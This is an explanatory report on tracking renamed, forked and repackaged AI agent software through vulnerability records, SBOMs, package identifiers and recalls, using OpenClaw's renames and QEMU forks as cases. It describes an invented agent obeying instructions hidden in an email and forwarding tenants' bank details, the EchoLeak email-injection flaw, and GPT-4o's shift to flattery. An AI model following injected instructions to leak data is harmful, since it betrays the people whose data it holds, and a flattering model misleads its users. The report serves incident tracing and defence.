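# Tracking Forked, Renamed and Modified AI Agent Software for Incident Reports and Recalls

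## What identifies a piece of agent software

An AI agent is software that works toward a goal over many steps by consulting an AI model and acting on the model's output. It may read files, send messages, run code or spend money. The *model* is the trained system that selects each action. The *agent framework* is the surrounding software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions. Many frameworks are open source, so anyone may copy one, alter it and publish the result under a new name. Users can often replace the model too, while keeping the agent's name.

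The freedom to copy, rename and modify agent software makes it hard to warn people about problems. When an agent leaks data, or a researcher finds a security flaw in it, people who run closely related software need to know, but their copy may have a different name from the one in the warning. Carmakers and drug manufacturers have long handled a similar problem through recalls, and software engineers use vulnerability records and component inventories, among other tools. All of these methods are of little use until somebody can identify the affected product.

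### One deployment and its parts

In an invented case, a letting agency in Leeds runs an agent that reads tenants' emails and books repairs. The agent receives an email with instructions hidden in its text (a *prompt injection*), follows them, and forwards a folder of tenants' bank details to a stranger. Somebody then has to find every similar *deployment*, meaning every running installation of an agent that could do the same thing. The agency says the agent was Marlpit, but that is the name of the framework, which is only one of at least seven facts needed to identify the software.

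| Part | In the Leeds deployment | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Marlpit | Anyone running Marlpit, under any name |
| Code version | Release 2.3.1, plus two local edits | Versions with the same faulty lines |
| Model | Larch 4 | Agents of any make that call Larch 4 |
| Instructions | "Act promptly on requests in emails" | Operators who copied the same template |
| Tools | Mailbox, calendar, file store | Agents that read outside mail and can send files |
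| Settings | No human approval before sending | Deployments with approval switched off |
| Operator | The letting agency | Whoever can stop or repair each copy |

Which rows matter depends on the cause of the incident, which nobody knows at the start. If Marlpit's code passes email text to the model as though it came from the user, investigators should look for other products built on Marlpit. If the cause is that Larch 4 is unusually easy to fool, they should look for every product that uses Larch 4, including those that don't use Marlpit.

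In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide an agent into the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the scaffolding (the framework code that connects them). They want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, because investigators need these to group cases from the same system and to reconstruct what happened. They also ask for tool versions and runtime details such as temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies.

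*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to give a longer list of what a security incident report should contain. It separates the tools an agent could use from the tools it did use, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised at the time. Its table of reporting elements includes tool versions but has no separate entry for the model's name and version. That may be a small omission for reconstructing one event from full logs, but it is a large one for finding other deployments at risk.

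Even a match on all seven rows would not prove that an incident in one agent could happen in another. An agent assembles tools, data and sometimes other agents while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. They list whether an incident generalises from one agent to others as an open research problem. Comparing the parts of a deployment narrows the search for affected copies, but somebody still has to test the copies it finds.

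### Repositories, commits, releases, packages and hashes

The code version has the most exact vocabulary of the seven parts. A *repository* stores a project's code and the recorded history of that code. A *commit* is one point in that history. In Git, the version control system most projects use, a commit records the state of the files, the author, the date and its *parents*, the commit or commits directly before it.

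A *release* is a version that the maintainers have packaged for other people to use. GitHub's *About releases* explains that each release is based on a tag, a label that marks a specific point in the repository's history. A *package* is software that an installer can fetch from a public registry. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, publishers identify a package by name and version, as in marlpit@2.3.1. According to npm's *About packages and modules*, a name without a version refers to whichever version is currently tagged "latest". So "we installed marlpit" can refer to different code in March and June.

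A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file's contents. Identical contents always produce the same hash, and two different files almost never share one by accident. Git names every commit and stored file by such a hash. SWHID's *Terms and definitions*, part of a standard for software identifiers, calls this kind of name an intrinsic identifier, meaning one that anyone can compute from the object itself without consulting a registry.

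If the copy in Leeds has the same hash as the published release 2.3.1, it is release 2.3.1. But the agency made two local edits, which make the hash nearly useless for tracing the copy to that release. For example, the SHA-1 hash (the kind Git has traditionally used) of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6. If "dog" is changed to "cog", the hash begins de9f2c7f, and comparing the two hashes doesn't reveal that the sentences differ by only one letter. According to *Approximate Matching*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, when two hashes differ, the files may be unrelated or may differ by a single bit.

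Three methods each partly solve this problem. The first hashes each file separately. If somebody edits one file in a project of a thousand, the other 999 keep their hashes, and an overlap that large is strong evidence that the two versions are related. The second uses the commit history. Git includes the parents' identifiers in the data it hashes to name a commit, so the name fixes the commit's entire ancestry, and two repositories that contain the same commit must share everything before it. The third is approximate matching, in which tools such as ssdeep and sdhash estimate how similar two files are. NIST notes that the work of comparing each file with a large database has held this method back.

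### Rename, fork, repackaged edition, model swap

Suppose Marlpit's maintainers lose a trademark dispute and call the project Chalkway. This is a rename, meaning the same code has a new name. The old commits keep their identifiers, so the code stays traceable after somebody moves or renames it, as Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)* explains. Names in registries and old warnings are not traceable in this way, so a user who searches for "Chalkway" will not find a warning about "Marlpit" unless somebody has linked the two. The agent framework OpenClaw has gone by three names and has had this problem. Pure renames are also uncommon because a project's name appears inside its own files. The first release of Chalkway will therefore differ slightly from the last release of Marlpit, and a hash of the whole package will not match.

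A fork is a copy of a project that is developed separately from the original. A consultant in Porto copies Marlpit at release 2.3.1, names the copy Dunnock and adds invoice handling. Marlpit is now Dunnock's *upstream*, the project it came from. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) defines two repositories as forks of each other if their histories share at least one commit, which a computer can check. This definition includes copies on different hosting sites and copies made without a site's "fork" button. It also includes many forks that hardly matter. More than 40% of the repositories on GitHub are forks, and many are short-lived personal copies that contributors make to propose a change.

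Dunnock inherits the flaws Marlpit had on the day of the copy. When Marlpit's maintainers fix one, the fix reaches Dunnock only if someone copies it over. The consultant's later commits have identifiers that do not exist in Marlpit's repository, so, as Lefeuvre and colleagues observe, a vulnerability database built only from the upstream history will not include them. A repaired Dunnock may also look unrepaired. Git's cherry-pick command copies a single change onto a different line of code and records it as a new commit, so Dunnock may have Marlpit's fix without its identifier, and anyone who searches only for that identifier will miss the fix.

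A repackaged edition puts the same code inside another product. A software company bundles Marlpit, unaltered, into Rookery Office, a property-management suite with its own installer and version numbers. A hash of the installer doesn't reveal Marlpit, but the hashes of the unpacked Marlpit files match the originals exactly. Rookery's customers may not know that they run an agent framework. There may also be no shared commit, since the company can copy the files without their commit history.

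A model swap changes an agent's behaviour but not its name. To save money, the letting agency edits one line of its settings so that Marlpit calls Larch 4 Mini instead of Larch 4. Every hash of Marlpit's code stays the same. The cheaper model may be more likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and the code's history would not show this.

An agent's behavior can change even if its operator leaves the settings alone. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which kept its name but became markedly more flattering and agreeable. Ezell and colleagues cite this episode and another from the following month, in which a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, with no new model involved, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. From outside, a user could hardly have told a changed model from changed instructions, since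 in both cases the software behaved differently under the same name.

### Incidents, vulnerabilities, inventories and recalls

Four kinds of record bear on the Leeds case, and people consult them for different reasons.

Ezell and colleagues quote the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, under which an AI incident is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a *hazard*. Other definitions count near misses as incidents, and this broader sense is more useful for tracing software because a near miss in one place can warn people running the same software elsewhere.

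A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that somebody could exploit to harm security, whether or not anyone has. A *CVE record* gives a publicly known vulnerability a single identifier, and people consult it to learn which products contain the flaw. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that, as in Leeds, let hidden instructions in an email make the agent give up private data. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and it received a CVE identifier without anyone having to prove that a customer had suffered a loss. By contrast, Ezell and colleagues treat the GPT-4o update as an incident, but it involved no attacker and no breach of security, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advised against recognising a vulnerability where there is no security impact.

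Version 4.0 of those rules, which bound the *CNAs* (the organisations with authority to assign CVE identifiers), also affected how forks were identified. If several products were vulnerable because they shared the same code, a CNA had to use one identifier for all of them. If it was unsure whether they shared the code, it was advised to assign separate ones. Marlpit and Dunnock would therefore get one identifier or two depending on whether somebody at the CNA knew of their common history. A record needed to name only one affected product, so an entry for Marlpit could have left out Dunnock. The CVE Program's newer *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

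A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, works in the other direction, from a product to the components inside it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which updated its minimum requirements for SBOMs in 2026 with partner agencies from many countries, describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, or list of ingredients. Separate security advisories identify which components are dangerous. CISA wants the list to be complete enough that a reader who does not find a vulnerable component in it can conclude that the product is safe from that flaw. That conclusion can be wrong if the SBOM and the advisory use different names. If Rookery Office had used Dunnock, and its SBOM listed "Dunnock" while the advisory listed "Marlpit", the reader would wrongly conclude that Rookery Office was safe. CISA says that AI systems may need further elements, but its document adds none for them.

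A *recall* is an effort to find affected products already in use and have them repaired, disabled, returned or removed. A *withdrawal* only stops further supply, so deleting release 2.3.1 from the download page does not affect the copy in Leeds. For products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, eCFR's *Recall communications*, a section of the federal regulations, makes the recalling firm responsible for notifying its direct customers, who should notify theirs where appropriate. A neighbouring section, which FindLaw reproduces, provides for effectiveness checks to verify that everyone the recall is meant to reach has received the notice and acted on it. Under another section in eCFR, the firm's status reports should state how many recipients responded, how many did not, and how many products each recipient returned or corrected.

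Marlpit's maintainers could not fill in such a form. GitHub will notify users who have asked to hear about new releases, and it shows the maintainers how many times people have downloaded a release, but not who downloaded it.

### From one affected copy to the others

The test for a coding agent is the same as for a car or a vial of medicine. An investigator who starts with one affected copy should be able to find its ancestors, descendants and current users, and proof of correction.

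Ancestors are usually the easiest to trace, at least for code that has kept its history. The investigator in Leeds identifies the commit behind release 2.3.1 and follows its parent commits back until the faulty lines disappear. The model has ancestors too, since developers often build one model from another, but nothing in Marlpit's repository records them.

Descendants are harder to find because a Git commit lists its parents but not its children. Marlpit's history therefore contains no trace of Dunnock. To find it, someone must search other people's repositories, as Lefeuvre and colleagues do with a large archive of public code. That search will miss private copies and anything whose maker discarded the history.

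Current users are also a separate group from the people who downloaded the software. Dunnock might have a thousand downloads but only three live deployments, or one company might have downloaded it once and installed it for a thousand clients. The investigator needs to reach the operators, because only they can change the agent's settings or switch it off.

Proving that a flaw has been corrected requires evidence from the running copy. A fixed release on a website does not show that the agency in Leeds has installed it, restarted the agent and kept its two local edits from bringing the flaw back. If the fault was in the model, the framework's version number does not show that it was fixed, and the operator would have to record which model the agent now calls and send the agent the malicious email again.

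## OpenClaw and its three names in vulnerability records

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, its repository had about 388,000 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The project changed its name twice within three days in January 2026, just as researchers were reporting serious security flaws in it, so the records of those flaws mix old and new names.

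### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

The original name, Clawd, was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and the software went by Clawdbot. OpenClaw's announcement says Anthropic's legal team "politely asked us to reconsider" the name. *Agentic AI security*, by the security company Tenable, dates the change to Moltbot to 27 January 2026 and the change to OpenClaw to 29 January, and calls both trademark rebrands. But Steinberger says he dropped Moltbot because he had chosen it in a hurry, after two nights without sleep, and didn't like it.

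Other people took names on X, GitHub and npm during the first rename. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger describes having two browser windows open on X, one to release the old account name and one to reclaim it for an empty account. In the five seconds between the two clicks, somebody else took the name, then used it to promote crypto tokens and serve malware. On GitHub, he renamed his personal account by mistake, and by the time he noticed about 30 seconds later, a stranger had the old name and was serving malware from it. On npm, somebody registered a package name he needed, probably "moltbot", while his upload was still running.

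Tenable also reported that crypto scammers had seized the old handles on X and GitHub and were promoting a fake token to the project's 60,000-plus followers. Tenable gives the lost GitHub handle as @clawdbot, but Steinberger remembers losing his personal one. In both versions, strangers took the released names almost immediately. Steinberger's friends at GitHub took a few hours to clean up, and X took about a day.

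Steinberger planned the second rename in secret, registered the new names beforehand and invented decoys. This time nearly everything worked, but he had to give the old domains to Anthropic and could not leave redirects on them, so old links would lead to an error page. Somebody had also put up a malware-serving copy of the project's website.

The code moved to the repository openclaw/openclaw, and GitHub normally forwards visitors from a repository's old address. npm doesn't forward old package names or let publishers rename packages, so the project published a new package called openclaw and left the old one, clawdbot, in place.

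### How a scanner matches a record to installed software

A vulnerability scanner starts with an inventory of installed software, which it may get from a package manager's files or an SBOM. For each item, it looks for records with the same product identifier, then checks whether the installed version falls within the range the record marks as affected. If the identifier is wrong, the scanner never checks the version.

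Scanners can use three kinds of identifier. The simplest is the pair of vendor and product names that the CNA types into the CVE record it writes. Another is a CPE name, which comes from a central dictionary kept by NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A CPE name for OpenClaw begins with cpe:2.3:a:openclaw:openclaw, where "a" means application and the next two fields are the vendor and product. The version follows.

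The third is a package URL, or purl, such as pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24, which gives the registry, package name and version. It uses the same words that a person types to install the package, so nobody has to look it up in a dictionary. This makes purls a good fit for open-source software, where the vendor may be one person.

All three methods normally look for an exact match, so a scanner won't connect "clawdbot" to "openclaw" without extra information.

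### Two flaws, two sets of names

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw's control page, which a user opens in a browser to manage the agent. The page connects to a gateway, the program that runs the agent, and it took the gateway's address from the link the user clicked. An attacker could send a link containing the address of their own server, and the victim's browser would connect to that server and send it the secret token that controls the agent. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains that the attacker could then change settings and run code on the victim's machine, even if the gateway accepted connections only from that machine.

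The official entry is *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that operates the CVE Program. It lists "OpenClaw" as both vendor and product, and its description begins with all three names, "OpenClaw (aka clawdbot or Moltbot)". The entry's package URL was still pkg:npm/clawdbot in a copy kept by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) with data from 11 October, more than eight months after the rename.

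CVE-2026-24763 was a flaw in how OpenClaw ran commands inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment meant to limit damage. An authenticated user who could control the PATH setting could influence which commands ran there. MITRE's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026) lists "clawdbot" as both vendor and product, gives no package URL, and does not contain the word Moltbot. GitHub, the CNA, reserved the identifier on 26 January, one day before the first rename, and published the record on 2 February, four days after the second. That timing may be why the title has the new name and the product field has the old one.

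Both flaws scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and both affect versions before 2026.1.29. Whether a search finds them depends on the name and the field:

| Search | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-24763 |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenClaw" anywhere in the text | Found | Found |
| "Clawdbot" anywhere in the text | Found | Found |
| "Moltbot" anywhere in the text | Found | Missed |
| Vendor and product "openclaw" | Found | Missed |
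| Vendor and product "clawdbot" | Missed | Found |
| Package URL pkg:npm/clawdbot | Found | Missed |
| Package URL pkg:npm/openclaw | Missed | Missed |
| CPE openclaw:openclaw | Found from 13 February | Found from 13 February |

A person reading the records can easily recognise the software, at least by the first or last of its three names. Of the searches a scanner would run, only a search by CPE name finds both records, because NVD used openclaw:openclaw for each. But NVD didn't add that name to the first record until 13 February, eleven days after publication, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same CPE name for the other flaw, in an entry last modified on 13 February. The 3 February version of NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) lists no affected products. That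 day, CISA noted in the official record that a proof-of-concept attack existed. A scanner that relied on NVD's CPE names had nothing to match for the next ten days.

NVD's dictionary entry, *OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot) 2026.1.141 for Node.js* (2026), includes the old name in its title and links to the clawdbot page on npm. The title and link are notes for human readers, however, and the CPE name itself contains only "openclaw".

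The version number in that entry is also odd, because OpenClaw numbers its releases by date and 141 is not a valid day. The entry probably refers to release 2026.1.14-1, with the hyphen missing. If so, a scanner comparing the numbers would place 141 after 29 and wrongly treat this release as newer than the fix.

### The flaw under one name and the fix under another

The package named in the first record, pkg:npm/clawdbot, is the right one for people who installed the software from npm, even though the project has since been renamed. Snyk, which sells vulnerability scanners, lists 37 versions of the package on its *clawdbot* page, the newest dated 25 January 2026. The fixed version, 2026.1.29, came out on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), and by then the project was called OpenClaw. So all the listed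 versions have the flaw, and a scanner that matches on the old package URL will correctly flag them.

The record implies that version 2026.1.29 is safe, but Snyk's list has no clawdbot 2026.1.29, so a user who asks npm for the latest clawdbot gets another vulnerable copy. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting clawdbot package, versions* (2026) advised that a fix for the Docker flaw existed in the project's code but was "not yet published". That was true of the clawdbot package, but anyone who knew to install openclaw instead could already have the fix.

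Snyk's page for the package also rated its maintenance "Sustainable" about four months after its last release, because a new version had appeared within the past year. The page listed 13,978 downloads a week, but that figure is a twelve-month moving average, and much of it may come from the rush in January. It does not show how many old copies are still running.

Later records have the opposite fault. CVE-2026-28456, which lets someone with access to the gateway's settings run code, affects versions from 2026.1.5 up to but not including 2026.2.14. The early part of that range dates from the Clawdbot period, but the record's package URL is pkg:npm/openclaw. A scanner looking for pkg:npm/clawdbot would therefore miss a copy of clawdbot 2026.1.24, which is in the affected range. A copy of Snyk's clawdbot page from May listed only two direct vulnerabilities in the package.

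Databases also list the same flaw under different package names. GitLab's *GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj* (2026) concerns compressed files that could exhaust a computer's memory or disk when OpenClaw unpacked them. GitLab files it under clawdbot, although the advisory is dated 18 February, weeks after the last clawdbot package, and links to release 2026.2.14. The flaw's CVE record, CVE-2026-28452, gives the package URL as pkg:npm/openclaw. A tool that used this URL would warn a user of openclaw 2026.2.1, but a tool that used GitLab's package name would not.

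The CVE format already allows a fix, because one record can list several affected products. Whoever maintains the record could add one entry for clawdbot, with every version marked as affected, and another for openclaw, with its own range of affected versions. The change is a few lines of text, but the person making it needs to know the project's history.

### A list of six search terms

*OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) is a public page that gathers OpenClaw's vulnerabilities from several databases every hour. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, built it using OpenClaw. The page has an instruction near the top to search for six terms: openclaw, clawdbot, moltbot, clawhub, pkg:npm/clawdbot and pkg:npm/openclaw. ClawHub is the project's directory of add-on skills. The six terms form an *alias table*, a list of names that all lead to one project, but a person has to type in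 each name.

A copy of the tracker from 11 March 2026 shows why the list is needed. Its table of naming inconsistencies covers 81 CVE records, although the heading above the main list gives the total as 11. All 81 descriptions include "OpenClaw", but only five records have "Clawdbot" in the vendor, product, package or description fields, and only one has "Moltbot". Someone who installed the software in January and never heard about the renames would search for "Clawdbot", find five records and miss the other 76. Several of those flaws, though not all, were in the January versions, and this user is the most likely to be running an affected version.

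Gamblin's list has no dates and does not separate former names from related products. This hardly matters for a careful person searching by hand, but a scanner would need a record of which name the project used from which version onward, whether "clawhub" is the same software or a companion to it, and who confirmed the link. It would also need an end date for each name, because another publisher may later own it. Some SBOMs can record alternate names, which could carry part of this information into a company's own inventory.

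Even a complete alias table would miss flaws that have no CVE identifier. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, counted 255 security advisories on the project's GitHub page on 10 March, many of them without a CVE identifier. The security firm VulnCheck had offered to review 170 of these and possibly assign identifiers. An OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub's own advisory numbers were "fine at this stage, thanks", and MITRE objected that VulnCheck was using the procedure for claiming single vulnerabilities to claim a whole supplier. Gooding points out that most scanners and SBOM tools that companies use rely on CVE identifiers, so they may miss an advisory that has only a GitHub number.

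By June 2026 the aggregator page *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 CVE records for the npm package openclaw. In July its companion page, *openclaw clawdbot Vulnerabilities*, listed 10 for the product name clawdbot. A count by vendor, which includes related products such as a Windows client, had reached at least 680 by early December. Each number counts a different thing, so together they don't show a trend. They also don't measure how dangerous OpenClaw is compared with a less famous agent that fewer people have examined. Steinberger complained that many early reports concerned people who had put a local control page on the public internet against his documentation's advice, though he later accepted that such flaws count.

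### Package URLs and the change at NVD

The CVE Program added a dedicated field for package URLs in version 5.2.0 of its record format, in October 2025. A CNA that knows the npm name of an affected package can now include that name when first publishing the record, and a scanner can use it without waiting for NVD to choose a CPE.

The field is optional, however. Both of the records above use version 5.2 of the format, but only one has a package URL. Of the 81 records in Gamblin's table, 48 have one. None of the records published from 2 to 21 February do, while all those published from 27 February onward do. Perhaps different CNAs wrote the two groups. A scanner that relied only on this field would have missed three weeks of warnings about one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

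A package URL also does not by itself account for renaming. It identifies a package in a registry precisely, but when a project moves to a new package, the old URL still refers to the old one, and somebody has to record that the two belong together. GCVE's *OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot) 2026.3.12 for Node.js* is an attempt to connect CPEs with package URLs. It maps a CPE to pkg:npm/openclaw and to the GitHub repository. The mapping correctly omits Clawdbot, since the release is from March, but the old name is therefore again missing from the part a scanner reads, even though it is in the entry's title.

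The names that CNAs choose became more important when NIST decided, on 15 April 2026, to limit which CVE records NVD *enriches* with CPE names, a severity score and other details. NVD used to aim to enrich every record. Since April it has enriched only priority records, such as those for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The others still appear in the database, but they may have no CPE name from NVD.

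In February NVD's analysts fixed the mismatch between OpenClaw's two records by giving both the same CPE. They might not do that today for a new record like the one for CVE-2026-24763, which had the old name as vendor and product and no package URL. NVD would not have prioritized OpenClaw's records for known exploitation either, because none of the 401 that the aggregator counted in June was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Companies that still match by CPE can buy enriched data, use another public source or add the missing names themselves, but each option requires somebody other than NVD to know that Clawdbot became OpenClaw.

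### One name for two projects

Renaming gives one project several names, but different projects can also share a name. An alias table can make this second problem worse by linking a name to the wrong software.

OpenCode is the clearest case among coding agents. Kujtim Hoxha wrote the original, a program for working with AI models in a terminal, and in 2025 took it to Charm, a company that makes terminal software. Developers at another company, SST, who had also worked on OpenCode, kept the name for their own version, so for a while two programs were called OpenCode. Charm then renamed its version Crush, and SST's OpenCode became the better known of the two.

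The code first named OpenCode continues as Crush, and a different codebase now uses the name OpenCode. A flaw reported in "OpenCode" in the spring of 2025 may therefore matter to people who run Crush today, while one reported in 2026 almost certainly concerns the other program. If a table listed "OpenCode = Crush", users of both programs would get both warnings, including some false alarms. The entry needs a date and, better still, the address of the repository.

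OpenClaw's fame has produced many near-copies of its name. The npm package *clawbot*, without the "d", comes from a group called the CMDOP Team, according to its registry entry, and uses date-based version numbers much like OpenClaw's. The security company Socket preserved the description of version 2026.02.25, which read "ClawBot is now OpenClaw" and directed users to CMDOP's own software. The next version dropped the claim. An alias table built from package descriptions that week would have wrongly listed clawbot as another name for OpenClaw.

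ecosyste.ms' *@nirholas/clawdbot* is a harder case. The package has the same description as the original clawdbot but a different publisher, and its version number, 2026.2.1, is later than any on Snyk's list for the original. It could be a faithful copy, a modified one or something else entirely, and only its files would settle the question. Its package URL, pkg:npm/%40nirholas/clawdbot, includes the publisher's name, so a scanner can at least tell the two apart. The same feature separates the real openclaw from @shadanai/openclaw. That one needs no further study: GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Shadanai/Openclaw package* (2026) warns that it contains a remote-access trojan and that users should remove it wherever they installed it.

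An old name can also pass to a new owner long after a rename. GitHub forwards a repository's old address to its new one, but after an account is renamed, a stranger may take the old account name and create a new repository at the old address, which stops the forwarding. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular addresses, but not all. Hosts for AI models have a similar weakness. Programs often fetch a model by its author's account name and the model's name, so if the author deletes the account and somebody else registers the same account name, the same line of code can download a different model.

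Old vulnerability records still link to such addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026) links to an advisory under clawdbot/clawdbot, the project's former address on GitHub. If a record also gave the commit identifier, a reader could check whether the code at that address is still the code the warning was about.

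## Vulnerabilities that forks inherit

QEMU is an open-source program that imitates one computer's hardware on another. PANDA, which analyses how programs behave while they run, began as a fork of QEMU. It has been developed separately for more than a decade, and its developers have rarely adopted QEMU's later changes. When QEMU's maintainers fixed a high-severity flaw, CVE-2019-13164, the flaw remained in PANDA. Lefeuvre and colleagues call this a *one-day vulnerability*, a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched in a particular copy. An alias table like the one OpenClaw needs would not help trace the flaw to PANDA, because QEMU and PANDA are separate products that share an ancestor.

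### What a search of QEMU's history misses

The vulnerability database OSV can describe the versions a flaw affects as a range of Git commits. An *introduced* event gives the commit where the flaw entered the code, and a *fixed* event gives the commit that removed it. If nobody knows which commit fixed the flaw, a *last affected* event can mark the last version known to have it. For CVE-2019-13164, the range runs from e63c3dc, the first commit in QEMU's Git history, to the fix, 03d7712.

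OSV copies the repository named in the vulnerability record and lists every commit that comes after the flaw was introduced and lacks the fix. Anyone can then submit a commit identifier and get back the known flaws in that version. This works for PANDA commits from before the split, because QEMU shares them, but not for those from commit 16321d2 onward, which are only in PANDA. A PANDA user who looks up the current version therefore gets the same empty result as someone using a safe version.

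OSV could run the same analysis on PANDA's repository, but PANDA isn't in the record. Somebody would first have to find all of QEMU's forks on every hosting site, then examine their largely identical histories.

### Following a flaw across repositories

Lefeuvre and colleagues use the Software Heritage archive, which collects public source code from more than 400 million projects. The archive holds over 5 billion commits and stores each distinct commit only once, however many repositories contain it. The commits therefore form a single *commit graph*, in which QEMU and PANDA share their early history and then diverge. A commit's SWHID is the prefix `swh:1:rev:` followed by the hash that Git already uses, so a program can convert OSV's commit identifiers directly to SWHIDs.

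With the whole archive in one graph, a program can follow the links from parents to children, which a single Git repository does not record. For each flaw, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at the commit that introduced the flaw and mark it unpatched.
2. Move to every commit that has this one as a parent, whichever repository contains it.
3. Mark the new commit patched if it is a listed fix or if at least one of its parents is patched. Otherwise mark it unpatched.
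4. Repeat until no descendants remain.

The table applies these steps to a simplified history. Commits E and F are two ways PANDA's maintainers could bring in QEMU's fix.

| Commit | Found in | Parents | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, introduces the flaw | QEMU and PANDA | None | Unpatched |
| B, an unrelated change | QEMU and PANDA | A | Unpatched |
| C, fixes the flaw | QEMU | B | Patched |
| D, PANDA's first change of its own | PANDA | B | Unpatched |
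| E, merges QEMU's fixed code into PANDA | PANDA | C and D | Patched |
| F, copies only the fix into PANDA | PANDA | D | Unpatched |

This search finds D, which a search of QEMU's repository would miss. It also wrongly marks F as unpatched, because F contains the fix but does not descend from C. It could also wrongly mark E as patched. If the person merging the two versions resolves a conflict by keeping PANDA's old lines, E has a patched parent but still contains the flaw.

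### From 2.2 million forks to nine confirmations

Lefeuvre and colleagues ran the search on a May 2024 copy of the archive, made long before OpenClaw existed, and on OSV records from November 2024. They then narrowed the results to cases worth checking by hand. A "pair" here means one fork and one flaw.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Repositories with known flaws in OSV | 7,162 |
| Forks with apparently vulnerable commits of their own | 2.2 million |
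| Forks whose latest version appears unpatched | About 1.7 million |
| Of these, forks with over 100 stars and over 10 forks | 1,364 |
| Pairs with a severe flaw and a recently active fork | 1,040 |
| Pairs where the fork still has every file the fix changed | 586 |
| Pairs audited by hand | 195 |
| Pairs judged real | 135 |
| Pairs confirmed by maintainers | 9 |

A few heavily copied projects account for most of the forks. Starting repositories had an average of 432 potentially affected forks, but a median of 5. More than half of the commits marked vulnerable, 86.3 million out of 158.9 million, existed only in forks, so a search of the original repositories would miss them.

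The 1.7 million figure counts forks whose latest version descends from a flawed version but not from a recognised fix. It is not a count of exploitable products, because nobody tested whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and many of the forks are inactive or personal copies that nobody runs. Forks also diverge from the original code, and more than two in five of the 1,040 pairs dropped out because at least one of the files that the fix changed was no longer in the fork.

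For the 195 remaining pairs, one of the researchers read each fix and checked whether the fork lacked it. The fix was missing in 135 pairs, which gives a precision (the share of alarms that were real) of 0.69. But one fork accounted for 100 of the 195 pairs and another for eight, and without those two forks, precision falls to 0.60. The researchers could not estimate how many vulnerable forks they missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

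Maintainers sent 13 replies, confirming nine cases and rejecting four. The maintainers of Sony's community version of Linux for Xperia phones fixed the problem within days. Most of the others accepted that their fork was vulnerable but lacked the people to fix it, so a warning alone would not have been enough.

### Copied fixes and other false alarms

The precision of 0.69 already accounts for copied fixes. Git's cherry-pick command can record the original commit in the new commit's message, but this is optional, and the search of the full archive recognised only copies with such a note. For the forks in the audit, the researchers also compared *patch IDs*. A patch ID is a hash of the change a commit makes, so a copied fix normally has the same patch ID in both projects.

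Without patch IDs, precision was only 0.41. If the 135 real cases made up 41% of the pairs, there were about 330 pairs before this correction, and in about another 135 of them the fork already had the fix. The 1.7 million figure has not been corrected in this way. Multiplying it by 0.41 would not give the true number, because that rate comes from popular, active forks and severe flaws, and most of the 1.7 million forks are not popular. Software Heritage is adding patch IDs to the whole archive, which should remove many of these false alarms. Patch IDs would still miss a fix that somebody rewrote for the fork, so Lefeuvre and colleagues suggest putting the CVE identifier in the message of any commit that fixes a flaw in a different way.

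An imprecise starting point causes false alarms as well. OSV's record *CVE-2025-53098* covers a flaw in Roo Code, a coding agent forked from another agent, Cline. The affected range starts at "0", which means that nobody identified the commit that introduced the flaw, so every commit before the fix counts as affected. Lefeuvre and colleagues' method replaces "0" with the first commit in the repository's history, which in a fork may be the first commit of its upstream. The search could then flag Cline and its other forks, although the flaw concerns Roo Code's own configuration files.

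Another approach is to compare the code itself. *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) took 38 security fixes from Bitcoin and Ethereum and searched 16 projects that had reused their code for passages resembling the unfixed versions. It found 101 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 13 of the projects. Its precision (the share of reported cases that were real) and recall (the share of real cases found) were both 91.8%. This method can recognise a copy whose maker discarded the commit history, but somebody has to choose the projects to search.

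Yi and colleagues also measured how long forks took to release fixes. Of the six Bitcoin forks with enough repaired flaws to compare, only DigiByte kept up with Bitcoin's schedule. The other five mostly took more than 200 days to release a fix. Ethereum's forks were faster, releasing half of their fixes within 100 days.
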